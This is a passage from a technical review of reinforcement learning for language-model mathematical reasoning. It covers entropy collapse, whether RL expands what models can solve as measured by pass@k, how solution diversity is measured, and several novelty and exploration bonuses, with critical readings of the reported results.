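| Early | Common, correct | 0.30 | +0.204 | +0.087 |
| Early | Rare, correct | 0.02 | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Early | Wrong | 0.68 | −0.218 | −0.089 |
| Late | Common, correct | 0.88 | +0.088 | +0.017 |
| Late | Rare, correct | 0.02 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Late | Wrong | 0.10 | −0.090 | −0.016 |

Early on, both correct methods gain probability, but per unit of η the common one grows by 29% of its current probability and the rare one by 10%. Later, the rare method loses probability even though every use of it earns the full reward. This happens because the common method's score rises 44 times as much as the rare method's. If the rare method has a probability of 0.02, it starts losing probability once the common method reaches about 0.52.

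These are averages over many samples. In a single group of eight rollouts, the rare method is absent 85% of the time, and then nothing raises its score directly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not help, because all correct rollouts in a group get the same advantage. Zhou and Li (2026) describe the same feedback in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*: rarely sampled openings receive little training signal, so small initial differences between methods compound. Unlike in this example, methods in a real language model share parameters, so practice with one may also help another.

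The randomness of the choice, measured by entropy (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), also falls, from 0.70 nats early to 0.42 nats late. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If the common method reaches 0.99 and the other two split the rest, entropy is 0.06 nats. Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in entropy across the policy's token choices. It slows learning because GRPO needs rollouts that earn different rewards.

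Some loss of entropy is desirable, since a policy becomes less random when it stops using wrong methods. A policy that splits its choices evenly between two correct methods has an entropy of 0.69 nats, almost the same as the early policy above, which is wrong 68% of the time.

### Can RL reach solutions that the base model could not?

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k scores at large k before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models, including several produced by RL without SFT, did better at pass@1, but the base models caught up as k grew and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to follow reasoning paths it already had. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that prolonged, carefully controlled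 RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs through SFT, so the result does not show what long training does to a base model.

Part of the disagreement is about what "could not" means. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a base model could write any solution. Researchers therefore call a problem unsolvable when a fixed number of samples, often 256, all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) calculates that 256 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.2%. If RL raises a success rate from 0.01% to 10%, a user would call that a new ability, while someone interested in what the base model contains would call it amplification, and the same pass@k curve would fit both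 descriptions.

#### Problems that enter and leave the boundary

A model's pass@256 could fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They applied RL without SFT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, using about 7,500 problems, eight rollouts per problem and 20 epochs. After each epoch, they retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve, and these losses accumulated. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

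Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, meaning updates on problems where further improvement barely raises pass@k. If p is the probability that a single sample solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on such a problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but it cannot add the problem to the solvable set, and it concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often.

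One success in eight rollouts does not prove that p is 1/8, so Chen and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit over all values of p that fit the observed result. Problems with no success in eight rollouts accounted for 97% of the total expected benefit. They are a mixed group, though. A problem with a 5% success rate fails all eight rollouts 66% of the time, but the model would almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts.

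Updating only on these zero-success problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks, while updating on problems with more successes lowered it. The zero-success groups contain no correct rollout to reinforce, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. The experiment instead used rewards of −1, which lower the probability of the failed attempts and shift it to other outputs, some of them correct. Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence that RL expands what a model can solve, but this process is closer to uncovering rare solutions than to learning new ones.

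Chance also moves problems across the boundary. If a problem's success rate stays at 0.2%, the 256 samples contain no success about 60% of the time. Two evaluations of the same model would then show the problem entering the solvable set 24% of the time and leaving it 24% of the time. To test for this, Chen and colleagues take a problem that goes from no successes to c successes and compute how often all c would fall in the second set of samples if nothing had changed. This probability is about 3% for five successes but 50% for one, so a single correct answer is no evidence of learning.

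The proposed method weights each problem by its estimated benefit and skips problems the model solves in at least half of its rollouts. After this training, the model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@1 | Weighted method, pass@1 | Weighted method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 96.6 |
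| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 39.6 | 37.1 | 78.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On the first two benchmarks in the table, the method preserved the base model's range without extending it much. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30, from one training run. The results show that RL can raise accuracy without shrinking the set of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that the set grew. The method's pass@1 was also somewhat lower than GRPO's.

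#### Adding a few supervised examples

Cai and colleagues also targeted problems on which every rollout tends to fail, but they gave the model solutions to learn from. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the model on those solutions with SFT, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty.

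The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues call all five "base models", but only Qwen2.5-7B is one in the sense used here. Its pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% with the curriculum and fell to 26.7% with ordinary RLVR. Every round included SFT, so these results do not show that RL alone reaches new solutions. Cai and colleagues report no run with SFT alone, which would separate the effects of SFT and RL.

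Some of their figures are also questionable. They report that 226 of the 538 problems the starting models had failed became solvable after training, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they list 86 failed problems, while the reported pass@256 rates imply about 53. It is also odd that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on a strong reasoning model's outputs, started at 0% pass@1 on AIME 2024. This suggests the evaluation cut off or misread many responses. If so, part of the improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers in the expected form.

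#### What RL changed in the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a base model could already produce the solutions it gave after RL. They took 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. For these problems, RL made existing solutions more likely. But GSM8K is easy for a model trained on mathematics, and the result does not apply to problems that a base model almost never solves.

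Most of the study by Du and colleagues concerns a different starting point, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had been through SFT. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They tracked the same set of features across every checkpoint of the RL run. RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as step breaks and the delimiters around formulas. When they artificially added these features to the starting model, the share of responses with a correct answer in the required tags rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached by RL. Accuracy that ignored the tags changed much less. A further 2,000 steps of RL raised accuracy without the tag requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than presentation. This difference in training length may explain some of the conflict between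 short-run studies and *ProRL*.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RL without SFT to Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the trained model with the base model on 120 AIME problems. As in Yue and colleagues' work, the trained model had a large lead at pass@1 that was gone at pass@256. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models by sampling each token from the base model, except where the models disagreed about the most probable token. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the decoder used the RL model's choice.

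| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base with some RL tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The combination keeps nearly all of the gain at pass@1 and solves more problems than the RL model at pass@256, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. It also runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

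A few of the inserted tokens have a large effect. The RL model begins its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. Later token choices contributed more, but simple rules could not reproduce them. For example, inserting "Wait" at fixed places lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. This supports the earlier doubts about counting such words as evidence of reflection.

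Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL only sharpens the base model's distribution. If it does, making the base model favour its own probable responses should work about as well. Their sampler raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and renormalises. It added two to four points on MATH-500 across three base models but did not consistently improve scores on AIME, where RL roughly doubled the score of the 4-billion-parameter model. The sampler's responses also ended more often in repetition or without an answer, so its failure may be partly due to the technique. Still, the experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that RL only sharpens. RL changes which decisions the model prefers, but Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove it creates reasoning paths the base model lacked.

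### Where the alternative solutions go

For most mathematics problems, nobody has a list of all correct solutions, so researchers can count only those that appear in samples. Zhou and Li avoided this limit with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid expression, treating reorderings as the same. Solution coverage is the share of listed solutions that a model finds in 320 samples.

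They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older RL algorithm that GRPO simplifies. They also examined public checkpoints from a GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
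| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Zhou and Li describe a 67% contraction in the PPO run from step 50 onward, but the run still ends with slightly more coverage and a higher pass@256 than the base model. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs used the required format, so early training produced solutions the verifier could detect before later training narrowed their range. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss both changes.

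The narrowing also affected problems that the model could still solve. On 58 problems solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. No problem missed at step 50 was solved at step 275 with 320 samples.

A missing solution can mean that the model no longer starts it or can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li separated the two by giving the model the first number and operator, such as "4 ×", and letting it continue. At step 275, supplying this opening raised the chance of completing a valid solution of the designated kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. For 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275, it completed 53% of attempts when given the opening, about the same rate as at step 50. So RL had mostly stopped the model from choosing these openings but had left it able to complete solutions that begin with them. In the softmax example,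 this corresponds to a method that the model can still use but whose probability has become tiny.

Asking the model to use a different method raised coverage by only 0.014 on a set of 100 problems. Raising the temperature to 1.0 added 0.016 but reduced accuracy somewhat. Blending the weights of some of the network's later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 without lowering pass@1. These results suggest that novelty rewards would help most if they rewarded variety in the first few decisions of a solution.

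Countdown solutions are short, so the opening determines most of the solution. On ordinary mathematics, Zhou and Li compared Qwen2.5-7B with the model that Zeng and colleagues trained from it by RL without SFT. Across six benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510 and pass@64 barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.760, but the share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 0.780 to 0.444. A model can therefore solve the same set of problems in fewer ways without a drop in pass@k.

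In one GSM8K problem, for example, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 more than that, dropped 5 and has 110 left. Working backwards gives 110 + 5 − 15 = 100, and half of that is 50, the number he baked last year. Ten of the base model's 64 responses solved the problem this way. After RL none did, and 53 responses used the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. Both models solved the problem, so each had a pass@64 of 1.

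SFT gave a different result. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several solutions per puzzle and obtained a coverage of 0.709 at a pass@1 of 0.333. This agrees with Matsutani and colleagues' finding that SFT can add distinct solutions, though Zhou and Li deliberately included the variety in the training examples.

### What diversity measures count

A measure of diversity can rise because a model explores better, or for reasons that have nothing to do with exploration.

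| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without better exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Randomness of the next-token choice, averaged over positions | Higher temperature, synonyms, incoherent text |
| Distinct n-grams | Different sequences of n words as a share of all such sequences in the samples | Rewording, new notation, mixed languages, shorter responses |
| Distinct answers | Different final answers among the samples | More kinds of wrong answer |
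| Strategy clusters | Groups of solutions that a person or program assigns to the same method | Splits based on wording, invalid methods, more samples |

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, regardless of whether that token changes the method. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus", the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats, even though the method is the same either way. If a model chooses evenly between two methods at its first token and then writes 200 tokens without any randomness, its entropy averages only about 0.003 nats per token. Zhou and Li therefore measured entropy over the first calculation in a response, which reflects the choice of method better than an average over all tokens. Their program sorts the terms in each calculation, because otherwise 27 + 13 and 13 + 27 would count as different calculations.

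Distinct n-gram measures are also sensitive to wording, and they depend on length. Longer texts repeat common phrases, so the share of their n-grams that are distinct tends to fall. Zhang and colleagues' base model averaged 3,248 tokens per response and their RL model 6,504, so a raw comparison would make the base model look more diverse even if both models used the same methods.

Their counts show how much the choice of measure can matter. Among 16 responses to a problem, the number of different openings (the first 300 characters) fell from 15.6 to 3.2 after RL, while the number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. Much of the drop in openings may come from the model's habit of beginning with the same stock sentence.

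The number of different final answers is a poor measure of useful variety on problems with one correct answer. If sixteen responses give sixteen different answers, at most one is correct. Sixteen responses that all reach 40 on the divisibility problem by four methods count as a single answer. The number normally falls as accuracy rises, because more responses agree on the correct answer. A novelty reward that raises it may only be producing new wrong answers.

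Strategy clusters come closest to what people usually mean by exploration, but they also depend most on judgment. A program that groups solutions by vocabulary counts a translated solution as a new strategy, while one that groups broadly may label both subtracting the overlap and counting in blocks of 15 as "arithmetic". As Zhou and Li point out, clustering samples also misses any valid method that the policy never uses. A fair comparison would use the same number of correct solutions from each model on the same problems, because more samples yield more clusters and wrong solutions can also form clusters.

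### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k on final answers gives full credit to a correct guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right once in a thousand attempts on average, which adds almost nothing to pass@1.

| Chance of guessing correctly | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 92% | Almost 100% |

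Few models guess uniformly, but the second row is plausible because many problems have small whole-number answers or allow a solver to rule out most candidates. A model can therefore appear able to solve a problem at k = 256 without understanding it.

Guessing probably favours the base model in these comparisons, because a policy whose wrong answers vary is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a policy that repeats the same wrong answer. RL tends to make answers more uniform, so it can remove lucky guesses along with genuine rare solutions, and both losses look the same on a pass@k curve. The scoring rule can also reward guessing. Chen and colleagues accept a response if any of its boxed expressions matches the correct answer, which helps models that format answers badly but also lets a response offer several candidates.

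Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Most of these studies sample at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 and discard the least probable tokens at each step (those outside the top 90% or 95% of probability). A solution that needs a discarded token will never appear, however large k is, even though the model gives it some probability. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and found that none closed the gap between their RL model and the combined one.

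Evaluators can reduce the effect of guessing by also grading the reasoning, at least for problems that a model solves only once or twice in hundreds of attempts. Those few responses determine whether a problem counts as newly solvable or lost, and reading them takes little effort compared with generating the samples. Evaluators can also use a task like Countdown, where the answer is the whole expression and a program checks every step.

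## Novelty measured from the model's own probabilities and internal states

During RL, the training program records the probability the policy gave to each token it wrote, and it can read the network's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers representing the text so far. Both might indicate novelty, and a bonus built from them needs no judge or list of known solutions. But both depend on a solution's wording as well as its method.

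### Entropy bonuses

The usual remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for the entropy of its whole next-token distribution at each position. Suppose a solution to the divisibility problem begins with a choice between subtracting the overlap, with probability 0.9, and counting in blocks of 15, with probability 0.1. Entropy measures how open this choice is, so it is 0.33 nats whichever option the model picks. A novelty reward should instead depend on how unusual the chosen option is. Surprise, the negative logarithm of that option's probability, does this, at 0.11 nats for the first option and 2.30 for the second.

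Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), object to entropy bonuses mainly because the bonus at a given position is the same whichever token the model picks, so it does not penalise a confident wrong choice.

But entropy is the average surprise: 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33. If surprise is the reward in the earlier formula for how training changes a method's score, Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − J), then J is the entropy, and the scores of the two options change by −0.20η and +0.20η. Raising the entropy directly would change them by the same amounts. A surprise reward given to every output, right or wrong, is therefore an entropy bonus on average, at least for a single choice. This equivalence no longer holds when the program limits the reward's size, gives it only to correct outputs or computes it with a model other than the policy. All three changes are possible because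 each rollout has its own surprise.

### Surprise under the current policy

Dai and colleagues use the average surprise over a response of T tokens:

B = −(1/T) Σₜ ln π(oₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the policy and oₜ is the token at position t. They call this perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 have an average surprise of 0.83 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.3. The program adds the bonus to the task reward, subject to a cap and a weight that falls during training.

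Suppose the task reward is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Two correct responses with bonuses of 0.1 and 0.3 then receive 1.1 and 1.3 in total, and two wrong responses with the same bonuses receive −0.9 and −0.7. The unfamiliar correct response gets the most encouragement, and the confident mistake gets the largest penalty. Dai and colleagues prove this for an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward. The result follows almost directly from the definition, since a higher reward always means a larger relative increase in such an update. A drawback is that the least probable wrong responses are penalised least, and those may include incoherent text.

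Dai and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model, and ran GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of about 3,000 tokens per response. The bonus raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and pass@16 from 41.9% to 48.5%. On AIME 2025, pass@16 was 39.2% without the bonus, and the paper gives two different values with it, 42.5% in one table and 40.3% in another. Even the 6.6-point gain in pass@16 on AIME 2024 amounts to only about two of the 30 problems, and the paper does not report repeated training runs.

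The bonus also slowed the fall in entropy and kept confidence related to correctness. Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap shrank until it vanished, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. With the bonus, the gap persisted. This would be useful to anyone who picks among several answers by confidence. However, it would be expected from a reward that penalises confident mistakes most, and it is not evidence that the model used more methods. The bonus adds almost no computation, because GRPO already uses the token probabilities.

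The unlikeliness reward, which He, Fried and Welleck proposed in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), uses the order of the probabilities and ignores their size. The training program ranks the rollouts in a group by their probability under the current policy and favours the less probable ones. A reward of this kind can be written as

rᵢ × (1 − β (G − rankᵢ) / G)

where rᵢ is the task reward, G the number of rollouts, and the rank runs from 1 for the most probable rollout to G for the least. With eight rollouts and β = 0.2, a correct rollout earns 0.825 if it is the most probable and 1 if it is the least probable, and a wrong one still earns 0. Ranks have the advantage that one absurdly improbable token cannot inflate the reward. But the program always finds a least probable rollout, even when all eight use the same method and differ only in phrasing.

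### Surprise under a frozen reference model

Perplexity and rank under the current policy change with every update. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, argue that this makes the target drift with the policy and weakens the signal for diversity as training goes on. Suppose a correct method starts with a probability of 0.02, a surprise of 3.9 nats. If training raises its probability to 0.5, its surprise under the current policy falls to 0.7 nats, and most of the novelty reward for using it is gone. A frozen reference, a copy of the model that training does not update, still assigns the method a probability of 0.02, so the method's score stays at 3.9 nats.

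A bonus based on a frozen reference is stable, but it measures how far outputs are from the reference model, not how varied the current outputs are. When a policy has two correct methods, a bonus based on its current probabilities favours whichever method is rarer, which pushes towards an even split. A bonus based on the frozen reference keeps favouring the method that was rare at the start, even after that method has become the common one.

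Maniparambil and colleagues score each rollout by its 100 most surprising tokens:

s = average of the 100 largest values of −ln π_ref(token)

Then, among the correct rollouts for one problem, the bonus is

0.1 × (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

with a limit of 0.2 in either direction. If four correct rollouts score 4.0, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.1, their bonuses are −0.10, −0.05, −0.02 and +0.17. Wrong rollouts get no bonus.

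The restriction to 100 tokens matters because responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, nearly all of them predictable. If 100 tokens at decision points each add five nats of surprise, the average over the whole response rises by only 0.02 nats. Maniparambil and colleagues found that scores for the same problem had a standard deviation of 0.024 nats when averaged over all tokens and 0.276 when averaged over the top 100. Their formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference in scale, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the full average would give a negligible bonus. A better reason for the restriction is that small differences in formatting could outweigh the decisions in a full average.

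#### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues tested the bonus in a study of whether training on puzzles improves mathematics. They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which had been through SFT but not RL, so the study does not test RL without SFT. The model solved none of the four kinds of logic puzzle, so RL would have had little to reward. They first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. From that checkpoint they ran RL on the same puzzles twice, once with the bonus and once without. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, because GRPO was unstable with the long responses. Neither the fine-tuning nor the RL included mathematics problems. The table gives percentages on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

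| Stage | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29.0 |
| After SFT and RL with the novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 |

SFT accounts for seven of the 20 points gained in pass@32, ordinary RL for six, and the bonus for the last seven.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning. Ordinary RL reduced the number of tentative claims to be tested from 2.0 to 0.6 per response, and the number of backtracking passages from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus for unusual responses preserved more of this exploration within each response, with tentative claims falling only to 1.2 and backtracking passages staying at 0.41.

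One problem is to minimise (2 + 5y)(3x + z)(x + 3y)(2z + 5)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. One response from the model trained without the bonus derives a lower bound of 480, notes that the conditions for reaching it contradict each other, and gives 480 as its answer anyway. A response from the model trained with the bonus first assumes that x, y and z are equal and gets 784. It checks the derivatives, finds that this point cannot be the minimum, then starts again and reaches the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

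The evidence for the seven-point gain is weaker than this example suggests. The two RL models solved 20 problems in common, the bonus model solved another 16, and the ordinary one solved another nine. If neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to nine would occur about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, 24 of the bonus model's 512 attempts succeeded, so it typically solved a problem once or twice in 32 tries. The pattern meant to explain the gain, a tentative claim and backtracking close together, appeared in only three of the 24 successes, though it was rarer still in the failures (eight of 488).

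Results elsewhere were mixed. Pass@32 was slightly higher with the bonus on AIME 2025 (76.7% against 75.4%) and slightly lower on OlymMATH's easier problems (71.0% against 73.0%). On Bridges, one of the training puzzles, accuracy was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it.

An entropy bonus might have worked as well as the novelty bonus, since both reached a pass@32 of 28.0% in a smaller pilot. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20, so Maniparambil and colleagues scaled up only the novelty bonus. A full-size RL run took about 560 GPU-hours, after about 72 for SFT. The novelty bonus should add little to this, since the penalty for drifting from the reference model uses the same probabilities. The penalty works against the bonus, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

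### Counting in the space of hidden states

Because long responses almost never repeat exactly, the elliptical bonus compares directions in a space of features instead of counting exact matches. Each output has a feature vector φ, which can come from the model's hidden states. The program keeps a matrix Λ that starts as a multiple λ of the identity matrix I and grows with every output:

Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

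bonus = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

If the vectors are two-dimensional, λ = 1, and nine outputs have all landed at (1, 0), then the first diagonal entry of Λ is 10 and the second is still 1. A tenth output at (1, 0) gets a bonus of √(1/10) = 0.32, while an output at (0, 1) gets √(1/1) = 1. An output halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71), gets 0.74. The formula matches the count-based bonus for repeated outputs in a single direction, but it also gives an intermediate bonus to outputs that are only partly new.

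Tuyls, Foster and colleagues apply an elliptical bonus to language models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). The bonus uses the inverse of Λ, which a standard formula can update after each new vector without inverting the matrix again. With vectors of 4,000 numbers, an update takes a few tens of millions of multiplications, while a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 4 billion to write a single token. For a bonus given once per response, Dai and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they object that inverting Λ takes too much computation with long vectors.

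The quality of the vectors is a more serious problem. Dai and colleagues tested SimHash, a method that needs less computation. It multiplies a response's vector by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. These signs assign the response to a cell, and a response in a cell with n visits earns a bonus proportional to 1/√n. Most responses fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them. Dai and colleagues conclude that a single vector describes a long chain of reasoning poorly.

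The cells fill up because vectors that point in similar directions often get the same code. Two vectors separated by an angle θ get the same sign in each position with probability 1 − θ/180°. If the vectors for responses to mathematics problems are all about 10° apart, two of them share a 16-sign code about 40% of the time. The hash may discard useful differences between them.

The elliptical bonus can recover such differences if λ is small enough. Suppose that nine outputs are at (1, 0) and a tenth is at (1, 0.1). With λ = 1, the tenth output earns 0.33, while an exact repeat of the others would earn 0.32. With λ = 0.01, the tenth earns 1.05 and an exact repeat would earn 0.33. So the crowded cells are strong evidence against hashing, but weaker evidence against hidden states in general. The risk of a small λ is that it magnifies every small difference, including differences in phrasing.

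#### Counting by flipping coins

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate visits without any cells. Each time the policy reaches a state, the program draws d random numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains a network f to predict them from the hidden state. Since coin flips are unpredictable, the best possible prediction is the average of the flips drawn for that state so far. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, positive and negative flips partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/n. This gives

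(1/d) ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. Similar hidden states get similar predictions, so the network can also estimate a count for text it has never seen. With the 20 coins they used, random variation alone makes the estimate of 1/N uncertain by about 30%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that because each added token fully determines the next state, the only uncertainty about the value of a partial solution concerns the reward. They use 1/N as the variance measuring that uncertainty at each token, and show that the bonus for a whole response should be the square root of the summed variances. If every token has a variance of 1, a response of 10,000 tokens gets a bonus of 100, whereas adding up the square roots would give 10,000. Their final formula also divides the sum by the length of the response before taking the square root, which reduces the bonus to 1.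 This prevents the policy from increasing its bonus simply by writing longer responses, but it departs from the quantity they derived.

When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the network before RL, it gave its highest values to unusual reasoning, specialised mathematical terms and Python code. The model could not run code, so code was of no use in these problems. They therefore excluded it from the bonus, along with isolated tokens and those with low values. They needed these filters because a count-based bonus rewards anything rare, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

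RND, the video-game method that rewards errors in predicting a fixed random network's output, avoids counting. Gao, Pan and colleagues adapt it to language models in *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) by giving the predictor network a representation of the model's reasoning. Dai and colleagues point out that this approach also depends on good representations of long responses and requires additional networks. It would probably reward incoherent text too, since every garbled response would be a new input for the predictor, like the random pixels in Bhaskara and Wang's grid.

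### Disagreement among value heads

Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads that share one underlying model, and use the standard deviation of the heads' predictions as a bonus. If four heads predict rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 for a partial solution, the standard deviation is 0.25. If they predict 0.48, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, it is 0.01. The heads should agree where training included many similar examples and disagree elsewhere. The bonus applies to each token, so it can identify the step where a response becomes unfamiliar.

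In support of this interpretation, the average disagreement fell during training and was lower on the training problems than on problems from other sources. Dai and colleagues also prove that, if rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the disagreement converges to a constant multiple of the elliptical bonus.

The proof assumes that each head trains on a different random part of the data. If each head trains on a fraction ζ of the data, the constant is proportional to √((1 − ζ)/ζ), which is zero when every head trains on all of it (ζ = 1). The main experiments with two and four heads used ζ = 1, so any disagreement between those heads must have come from another source, such as different random starting weights. The four-head version still did about as well as those with eight or 16, and the link to counting can't explain its results.

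These runs also began from Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 46.5% with ordinary PPO, 46.6% with two heads, 48.5% with four, 48.1% with eight and 48.6% with 16. Pass@16 was much less regular. Four heads raised it by about 12 points on AIME 2025 but not on AIME 2024, while eight heads raised it by about ten points on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. Nothing in the method explains this pattern, which could be due to chance.

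### Gains and costs compared

The table compares each bonus with the same RL run without it. Scores are percentages, and only Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are base models.

| Bonus | Starting checkpoint | Benchmark | Without bonus | With bonus | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024, pass@16 | 41.9 | 48.5 | Almost none |
| Disagreement among 16 heads | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024, pass@16 | 36.0 | 41.9 | Additional heads on PPO's critic |
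| Surprise under a frozen reference | OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, after SFT on puzzles | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 29.0 | 36.0 | Scoring by the reference model |
| Coin-flip counts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025, pass@256 | 50.0 | 60.0 | A second copy of the model |
| Coin-flip counts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Spider (database queries), pass@16 | 82.9 | 85.6 | A second copy of the model |

Zhang, Li and colleagues say their policy starts from an SFT checkpoint, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they name for the mathematics runs, is a base model. They call the extra computation minimal and note that the second network can train in parallel with the policy, though it still has to fit in memory and process every response.

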